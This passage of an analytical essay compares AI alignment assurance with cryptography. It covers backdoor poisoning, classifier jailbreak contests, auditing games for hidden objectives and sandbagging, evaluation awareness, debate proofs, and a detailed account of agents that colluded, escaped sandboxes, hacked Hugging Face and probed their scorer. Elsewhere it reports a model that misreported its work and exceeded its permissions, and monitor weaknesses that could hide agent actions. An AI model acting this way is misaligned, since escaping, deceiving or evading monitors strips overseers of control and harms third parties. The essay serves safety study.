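*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives this reply some mathematical support. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, and uses them to teach it a secret rule for when to misbehave. If the model can learn the rule this way, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In tests on four language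 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the bad behaviour, and Kaneko points out that access to the weights doesn't automatically provide them. A developer who suspects that a model will misbehave in some rare situation usually has no such examples. The theorem also doesn't apply to an attacker who controls the weights or the randomness of training, so the malicious-trainer results remain relevant to anyone who uses a model from an untrusted source. They would also matter to alignment if developers let an AI system they couldn't trust train its successor.

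### Reading a network and breaking a cipher

There is also a case for optimism, because a network may well be easier to read than AES is to break. The patterns a network has to preserve help an attacker, but they may also help someone trying to understand it. After two rounds of AES, every bit of the grid depends on every bit that went in, and no intermediate value means anything to a person. A network, by contrast, benefits from keeping useful patterns where later layers can reuse them. The quotation-mark detector and the "spider" pattern are examples, and no engineer put either there. An interpretability researcher also has no key to recover, and can read every weight, change it and run the network again.

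AES is extremely hard to break, but it is not hard to understand. Its design fits in a short document, and is so regular that Daemen and Rijmen could prove a bound. AES hides the key and the message, but not how it works. Developers who want comparable assurance about a network need something like that bound, a statement that covers everything the network might do, and they won't get it just by finding more patterns they recognise.

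Being able to read only part of a network's computation could still be valuable if dangerous behaviour has to depend on that part. When Anthropic's researchers removed the most active word patterns throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing. A model would presumably need that kind of reasoning to plan an elaborate deception of its developers, though it might not need it for a habit it had learned to carry out automatically.

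## Can alignment methods be tested by open attack?

Nobody can calculate a bound on how a large model will behave, so outsiders have to look for its failures by attacking it. In an AI version of the AES competition, each developer would publish a model's weights, its training method and an exact definition of failure. Rivals would then spend years trying to make the model fail. No company has entered a leading model in a contest like that. The nearest attempts have tested a single safeguard or the people who inspect models.

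### A prize for getting past the filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters that Anthropic put around a Claude model. One checks what the user writes, while the other checks the model's answer as it is being written and can cut it off. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, mainly to stop people getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

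Someone building a weapon would need answers to many questions, so Anthropic was most worried about a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets past the filters on a whole list of forbidden questions. It offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find one that worked against a prototype. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. An improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than the unfiltered model, and Anthropic opened this version to the public for a week.

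A year later Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, presented a cheaper successor that judges each answer together with the question.

| Version | Effort by attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | Nobody found a universal jailbreak |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
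| Successor, January 2026 | Over 1,700 hours | No attack got all eight answers in the detail an unfiltered model would give |

These results are good by the standards of machine learning, where the first competent attacker has broken most published defences, but they are weaker than they look. Anthropic paid the winners of the public challenge $55,000 altogether, or about $15 for each hour that people spent attacking, which is too little to hire many experts. Schneier warned in 1998 that prize contests are poor evidence of security, partly because nobody knows how much skilled effort went into them. In February 2026, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. The attack triggered the filters many times before it succeeded, so a company that watches for repeated blocks has a chance of catching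 it.

Judging the attacks was harder than in cryptography, where anyone can check a recovered key. Anthropic used a language model to compare each answer with a list of topics, and an answer counted as sufficient if it covered at least a set number of them. With a different threshold, the same attack might have failed. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that two simpler measures, refusal rates and single-prompt tests, may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

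### Searching for a planted objective

An *auditing game* tests whether investigators can uncover a model's hidden objective. One team trains the model to have that objective, and other teams try to discover it.

In the best-known game, which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, the model's hidden objective was to get high scores from the *reward model*, the automated scorer that rates its answers during training. They trained the model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in such scorers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these flaws. The model went on to exploit the other five, which suggests it had learned the general aim and not just the 47 behaviors. They also trained it not to admit any of this.

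Four teams had three days to investigate. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team failed. It could only send the model messages and read its replies, which is about as much access as most outside critics of a commercial model have. Four teams are too few to draw statistical conclusions, but Kerckhoffs would have expected this pattern.

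The winners also had help that real auditors may not get. The training data contained documents describing the scorers' flaws, so a team that searched it could read about what the model was exploiting. An objective that arose by accident wouldn't come with such documents. The choice of objective was realistic, though. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the evaluation company Apollo Research, describes the company's earlier work with OpenAI, in which models increasingly put a grader's preferences ahead of users' instructions as training went on, even though nobody had planted that tendency.

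Later games have been less encouraging. Anthropic built an AI agent to play the auditor, and it solved the original game in 13 per cent of attempts, or 42 per cent when another agent pooled the findings of many investigations. In late 2025 the AI Security Institute ran a game about *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and the auditors couldn't reliably tell which. The sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well enough to defeat tests based on their answers, while tests based on internal workings wrongly flagged models that weren't sandbagging.

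Auditing games have one advantage over the AES competition because the organisers know what hidden objective, if any, they gave the model. They can therefore measure how often auditors miss a hidden objective or report one that isn't there. NIST couldn't measure how often cryptanalysts overlooked a weakness in an AES candidate, since nobody knew how many weaknesses there were. But an auditor's score on planted objectives applies to ones that arise unintentionally only if the two kinds are about equally hard to find, which nobody has established.

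### When AI models repair the failures

Finding a failure is useful only if someone can then fix it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, working as an automated researcher, had found ways to reduce ten common alignment failures without making the models less capable. The failures included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. Claude would propose a change to a model's training, measure the result and try again.

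Anthropic measured success by how much of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score each method closed. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap, while ideas from experienced human researchers closed 20 per cent. For example, if a model had initially deceived people in 40 per cent of test cases, the automated researchers' reduction would leave 6 per cent and the human researchers' would leave 32 per cent.

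A process that keeps whatever raises a score may select methods that exploit the test. Anthropic therefore checked the best methods on benchmarks that the automated researchers hadn't seen, on larger models, and with Petri, a program that simulates long conversations with difficult users. The methods still worked, including on models up to 4.7 times larger. This was better testing than many designers of image defences did. But Petri wasn't an adaptive attack, because nobody had designed it to defeat these particular repairs. A cryptographer would next give the repaired models to a rival team and pay it for each failure it found.

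### Outsiders inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These *embedded evaluators* could study models during training and question the people who build them. Both companies had reason to act, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test, and Anthropic's Claude models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, as Tom's Guide recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

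Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay for the work, although it said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

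The right to publish was harder to settle. Amodei had said evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports.

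Ten days later Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary a good deal:

| Evaluator and company | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
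| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves in advance which employees they may talk to |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
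| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has kept its promise with one evaluator, but OpenAI hasn't yet kept its own. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complains in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but regards the pilots as a retreat from what Altman promised.

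The pledge has led to access but not much evidence so far. In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, continuing work that began before the pledge. Transluce's pilot was not due to start until early December.

### Closed models and short lives

Embedded evaluation is a compromise with Kerckhoffs's principle. A cipher's designers lose nothing by publishing it, but anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to drop its safeguards. Companies therefore have a legitimate safety reason for secrecy as well as a commercial one. Secrecy also hid TETRA's weak cipher from the public for decades. But the AI evaluators have better terms than TETRA's manufacturers had, since they can publish conclusions and object to redactions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR may publicly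 dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic withheld.

A few approved evaluators can't replace letting anyone attempt an attack. The team that broke the Magenta cipher didn't need permission, but an evaluator whose findings embarrass an AI developer may find it harder to get access again.

Evaluators also have much less time than cryptanalysts. People have attacked AES for more than 25 years, and it hasn't changed. AI companies replace their leading models within months, sometimes before outsiders have finished evaluating them. METR's reviews of the August report appeared about two and three months after it. Some knowledge carries over because successive models share training methods, but a new model may have new faults. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*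 (2026) that it is hard to generalize results "outside of the specific settings" of the test.

### Models that recognise a test

A cipher gives the same output whether the plaintext comes from a bank or a cryptanalyst, but a language model may detect signs that a situation is artificial and behave differently. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*.

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against deceiving people, then counted its covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model often wrote in its chain of thought that someone was probably testing it. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened that belief and more common when they weakened it. The researchers couldn't rule out that the improvement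 came partly from the model recognising the tests.

Other models have shown the same awareness. Anthropic saw signs of it in about 13 per cent of automated scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to LiFO, a Greek news site. At one point the model wrote that it thought its testers were testing it and asked them to be open about it. Early in 2026 Apollo examined a version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

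These figures cover only what a model writes down, so they may miss signs in its internal activity like those in Sonnet 4.5's blackmail test. Developers can make tests more realistic, but a model that gets better at most tasks will probably also get better at spotting a staged test. Records of what models did in real use avoid much of this problem, which is a strong argument for embedded evaluators. Apollo plans to check whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion during internal deployment, as well as whether a test can provoke it.

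### Misuse and the model's own aims

Open attack works best as a test of defenses against misuse by users. Contestants do what a real attacker would do, through the same chat window, and they know when they have succeeded. If hundreds of people spend thousands of hours trying and fail, a casual criminal will probably fail too, though a government might succeed.

A model's own aims are much harder to test by open attack. In a jailbreak, the model does what the attacker wants. A model with a bad aim might ignore every attacker and act only when it sees an opportunity, which may never arise in the contest. Filters that block questions about nerve agents also don't stop a model from breaking into another company's server. Anthropic's models did this after Anthropic had tested them for misaligned behaviour as well as jailbreaks. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn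 us" of misalignment so severe. It has since added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model will look for a forbidden one.

Developers can turn part of this problem back into a contest by assuming that the model is hostile, having people play its part, and seeing whether the company's monitoring catches them. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaving agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Their attack didn't depend on any model revealing its aims or failing to recognise a test, but such exercises do require attackers at least as resourceful as the model they stand in for. A capable model would have far more than three weeks to study the monitors, and no reason to report any vulnerabilities it found.

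## Can there be a security proof for an aligned AI?

Contestants and staff who attack an AI model can rule out only the attacks they try. A security reduction covers every attack its threat model allows, so some cryptographers and AI researchers have looked for an equivalent for alignment. They would need a game that defines failure, a hard problem, and a reduction showing that any attacker who wins the game could also solve the problem.

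Even defining failure is difficult. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped define secure encryption, said in a magazine interview excerpted in *Slipping past security targets* that she doesn't know what it means to align a model with human values, "since human values seem to be a moving target". Many researchers therefore pursue the narrower goal of getting an AI system to correctly answer questions that people can't answer or check by themselves.

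### Two debaters and a judge

In an interactive proof, the verifier can be much weaker than the prover. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version with two powerful AI systems and a human judge. Each system states an answer, and then they take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards that system.

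In one example, a system called the claimant says that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can check whether a single number is prime but can't count all the primes.

1. The claimant gives separate counts for the numbers below 500 and for the rest. These must add up to 169, so at least one of them is wrong.
2. The opposing system, the challenger, points to a half with a wrong count.
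3. The claimant splits that half in two, and the challenger again points to an error.
4. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks it.

Each round halves the range, so a debate about all the numbers up to 1,000 bits long would take only about 1,000 rounds.

Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate can settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and they describe it as an analogy. For real systems and human judges, they rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This assumption has the same role as the hardness of RSA in an encryption proof, and they say only experiments can show where it holds. In their small experiment, a classifier that saw 6 pixels of a handwritten digit was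 right 59.4 per cent of the time, and 88.9 per cent of the time when two competing programs chose the pixels.

### Human judgement as a black box

In principle, a single powerful system can also convince a weak judge of the answer to any problem in this class. But the method requires an exact mathematical description of the calculation, and nobody can describe human judgement that way. Theorists treat it as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false for calculations that can consult an oracle. Debate still works because the two systems can narrow their disagreement to one step and ask a person about that step.

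*Doubly-efficient debate* also removes the honest system's need for unlimited computing power. The honest system does little more work than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The proof has two parts, as in cryptography. *Completeness* means that a system arguing for a true claim will probably convince the judge, whatever its opponent does. *Soundness* means that a system arguing for a false claim will probably fail to convince the judge. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is, so a person might read a few disputed sentences of a long contract instead of all of it.

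However, the debaters must be able to write out a complete argument that a patient person could check step by step. An experienced researcher's hunch about which experiment to run may have no such argument behind it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had a computer check their proof for the case where people's judgements vary, but such a check can't establish how many real questions have a complete argument of this kind.

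### A flaw that nobody can find

Refuting a lie isn't always easier than telling one, as Beth Barnes described in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. For example, suppose the claimant says that an RSA number N, the product of two large secret primes, is prime. Both systems can check quickly that this is false. The claimant then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says of each one that it contains no factor of N. At least one of these statements must be wrong, but the challenger can't tell which without factoring N, which would break RSA. If it guesses, it will probably pick a range that contains no factor and lose.

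This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Cryptographers use hard problems to stop attackers, but here a hard problem protects the dishonest side. The failure resembles that of public-key schemes whose supposedly hard problems turned out to be easy, because in both cases sound reasoning rested on a false assumption.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that nobody has to find the flaw. One system, the *prover*, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim to continue with and marks its estimate as too high or too low. If the prover is right, it gains points in proportion to the estimate's error. If it is wrong, it loses points.

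Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says the estimate is too low, it has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 0.1 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 0.9. Its average gain is zero, so the prover no longer benefits from hiding a flaw.

### What the theorem covers

The main theorem describes debates with d levels of subclaims and q subclaims at each step. It also uses a number ρ (rho), which measures how sensitive an argument is to mistakes. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. The theorem has two parts:

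- **Completeness.** Suppose the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim, and ρ is no larger than the protocol allows. An honest prover can then earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness.** For every prover, there is an estimator that limits its average earnings to c/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here c is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and η is a small allowance.

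A prover that earns nearly the honest amount against such an estimator must therefore be right almost all the time.

The first part excludes delicate arguments. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug have positive results, then ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do, however many studies there are. For a 50-step mathematical proof in which every step is necessary, ρ is 50. An estimator can defeat a correct argument of this kind by expressing slight doubt about each step. The protocol then rejects a true claim, which is safer than accepting a false one but limits what the protocol can be used for.

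The second part guarantees only that a good enough estimator exists. The proof starts with a crude estimator and corrects it wherever the prover could spot an error, much as a cryptographic reduction builds a solver around an attacking program. But each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has, so in practice training would have to find the estimator some other way. Koblitz and Menezes objected to Bellare's proof for NMAC on similar grounds.

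The estimator may also be very large. Ignoring constant factors, the theorem allows it q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η² operations for an n-bit question, and each operation may consult the prover. With three subclaims per step (q = 3), four levels (d = 4), a ρ of 2 and a 1,000-bit question, an honest prover earns at least 0.031, while one that is right 90 per cent of the time earns at most 0.028 plus η. Telling them apart requires an η of about 0.001, which allows some 25 trillion operations. A trained estimator may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Loose reductions in cryptography have the same weakness.

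The theorem also assumes that people judge the final subclaims correctly. It covers only average performance, so a rare disastrous answer could still occur.

An earlier version of the theorem was wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had defined stability in a way that didn't support their proof. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, repaired it and became co-authors of the revised paper, dated July 2026. Nobody had yet relied on prover-estimator debate to control a dangerous system, whereas OAEP was already in an industry standard when Shoup found the gap in its proof.

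### Doing without the second system

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of which tells the truth. They tried to get similar guarantees from one untrusted system. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that this is impossible for some tasks that depend on human judgement. If changing any one of a million judgements would change the result, the judge would have to check them all.

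Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the task is *robust*, meaning that changing a small share of the judgements doesn't change the result. Suppose a task can tolerate errors in 1 per cent of them. A system must falsify more than 1 per cent to change the result, and about 460 random checks will catch it with 99 per cent probability. The number of checks is the same for a thousand judgements as for a billion.

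The full protocols are more complicated, because the answer to one question may determine the next question. The system first has to send a checksum of its questions and answers, so it can't change them to suit the checks. Some versions work even against a system with unlimited computing power. Others are more efficient but assume that the system can't break the cryptography they use.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because human judgement is unreliable. Developers could make a task more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps with random mistakes but not with errors that most people share, and a debater could look for questions that people reliably get wrong. Cryptographers accept a similar risk when they treat a real hash function as a random oracle in a proof, but a good hash function has far fewer known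 weaknesses than a human judge.

### A safety case built on debate

A theorem about debate can be only one part of the argument that a particular AI system is safe. Engineers in some industries write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

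In their plan, the company trains the system through debate and puts it in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, let the system work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and reset the data centre. Debate and training continue while the system is in use. The argument depends on four claims:

| Claim | Support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
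| Training has taught the system to play the debate game well | A proof that good strategies exist, and signs that further training brings little improvement | The system may avoid trying some strategies so that training can't reinforce them |
| A system that plays well is almost always correct | A theorem such as the one for prover-estimator debate | Judges may share biases, and nobody has shown that real research questions are stable |
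| The system won't become much less accurate in use | Continued training | Training may come too late if a single error can cause a disaster |
| A few errors can't cause serious harm | The sealed data centre and regular resets | The system may get out |

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case for alignment on this basis. They regard the first weakness as a major gap, since they know of no reliable way to show that a system has tried its best strategies. Experiments offer limited support for the second claim. Debate has helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but it hasn't shown the same benefit when debaters and judges had much the same information.

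The fourth claim looks weaker than it did in 2025. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. An escape would invalidate the safety case even if every theorem about debate were correct, much as the proofs for Bluetooth and SSH did not cover real devices.

Governments have begun to pay for theoretical work that could fill some of these gaps. The AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a research fund whose subjects include cryptography and complexity theory. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to the fund. The Australian government funded *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with the country's AI safety institute.

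### Safety cases before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for using safety cases mainly to justify systems they have already built. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

OpenAI has moved closer to that practice. In September 2026, around the time it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it published guidelines for documenting the risks of training its most advanced models. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for these documents and acknowledged that it couldn't yet make them as rigorous as the safety cases for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines include reviews of training data, tests for whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated, written dissents and approval by senior leaders.

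Zvi Mowshowitz praised the list in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but he doubted that completing it all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted OpenAI to record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. Such a safety case consists mostly of test results and procedures, so it can be useful without offering anything like a cryptographic guarantee.

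### Proofs about the outside world

David Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about what an AI system does to the world, as well as about whether its answers are correct. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches that use three components:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *specification* states which effects are acceptable.
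- A *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

For Yudkowsky's cauldron-filling robot, the specification might allow at most a one-in-a-million chance of a flood. The world model would describe the buckets, the water and the room, and the verifier would approve a plan only if it came with a proof that the risk was within that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues would make developers responsible for providing such evidence once their systems passed some level of risk or capability.

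The main objection is that nobody can trust the world model. If the model leaves out a leaking pipe, the robot may flood the room even though the proof is correct. Lindell's Bluetooth proof failed because of one such omission, in a protocol with only two devices and a few messages. A model of everything a general-purpose AI might affect would have to include people, markets and other AI systems.

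Supporters reply that a world model needn't predict exactly what will happen, because it can give a range of outcomes wide enough to include the true one, and the proof can cover them all. Developers can also limit the system to one well-understood job, compare the model's predictions with what happens, and hand control to a simpler system when the two differ. This seems a reasonable answer for a power station, where engineers already have good models and can often shut equipment down safely. It is less convincing for an AI system that writes software or advises a government, because people may not notice that the model is wrong until the harm is done.

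The specification also has to be right. A proof that the robot won't flood the room doesn't protect against harms its owner forgot to list.

### What filters can't guarantee

Cryptographers have also proved that some kinds of assurance are impossible. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) studied filters that block harmful prompts or answers without access to a model's internal workings. Their main results assume the existence of *time-lock puzzles*, messages that anyone can create quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computing time.

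On that assumption, some language models can't be made safe by any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model, because the filter can't distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. Filters on answers have a similar limit. For any model, there could be another that runs about as fast and gives harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's, even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

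Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't achieve alignment with outside filters alone. They apply this conclusion to Scientist AI, a proposed system without goals. Its designers hope it could also screen the actions of more dangerous systems. Ball and colleagues respond that it may miss harmful prompts if it is weaker than the system it screens, and they ask why anyone would still need the untrusted system if Scientist AI is equally capable.

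The theorems establish that such models can exist, but ordinary training may never produce one. Ball and colleagues admit that their main example's behavior is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before somebody exploited them. The attack on GKR, which came after years of contrived examples, gives them some support.

The results are compatible with the good record of Anthropic's filters in public tests, because a filter can stop nearly everyone who tries to get past it without guaranteeing that it will stop the next person. Inspecting the model itself might not provide a guarantee either, since Goldwasser and other colleagues had already proved that some backdoors can escape detection even by a tester who has all the weights.

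## Would a failing alignment method give warning and time for repair?

Developers who can't prove that an AI system is safe have to learn partly from its failures, as the people who maintained TLS did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this approach. A model trained for long tasks failed, while OpenAI's staff were trying it out, in ways that existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and used what it had learned to improve the training. On 20 July, the day OpenAI published this account, its investigators found evidence that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

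Yudkowsky expects this cycle to break down when it matters most, because a sufficiently capable misaligned AI would try to prevent people from repairing it, leaving it as unreachable as a lost space probe. Even a less capable system, if penalised for one harmful action, may switch to a similar one that barely avoids the penalty, as the AI does in his fable about smiles. TLS had a similar problem when the IETF hid padding errors and the attack returned, using timing instead.

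In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system that people can safely test operates under "a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Methods that worked on the weaker system may fail on the stronger one, just as tests on Earth may not show whether a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that they never explain why the two regimes should be so sharply divided. If capabilities grow gradually, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Visible accidents might also alarm the public and lead to regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", which Kraus considers too sweeping.

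### Two months of warnings

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards for the test. It ran many copies of each model as separate agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have been impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving one another messages on a shared server. They then got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

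Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected OpenAI's automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject those answers. They attacked mainly to find out more about the scorer. The scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

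OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left one another messages during training and reached the internet | A team noticed both, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Staff traced the activity to the test and the message board, but let the test continue |
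| 4–5 July | Crashed the shared server | Took the server offline, removed the agents' access and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Didn't notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Didn't notice |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own systems | Followed up an alert, stopped the tests and discovered the earlier break-in the next day |

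Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Like the certificate authorities that kept using MD5, OpenAI made large changes only after a demonstration. Part of the problem was that nobody connected what different teams had seen. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' chains of thought, but didn't run it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

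Saying that OpenAI contained the attack gives it too much credit. Hugging Face's security team responded to the break-in and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' activity against Hugging Face had fallen sharply by then. Many agents, including the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs, and the others had found little about the scorer.

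### Pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI reacted much faster once it knew. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible and locked away their weights. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the break-in and to early evidence that the coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused part of its development over safety.

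OpenAI also began requiring monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

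These changes didn't prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The company expects to "hit pause" again as new problems appear (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

The second pause lasted 11 days, during which OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its repaired systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company admitting that the agents broke out, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI said it found no easy way for them to do so without its monitors noticing. It fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

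Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses they had found in their own exercise against OpenAI's monitoring. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

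The clearest case of OpenAI acting on a warning in time is GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. The new model sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to exceed its permissions. OpenAI cancelled the release before any customer had used the model.

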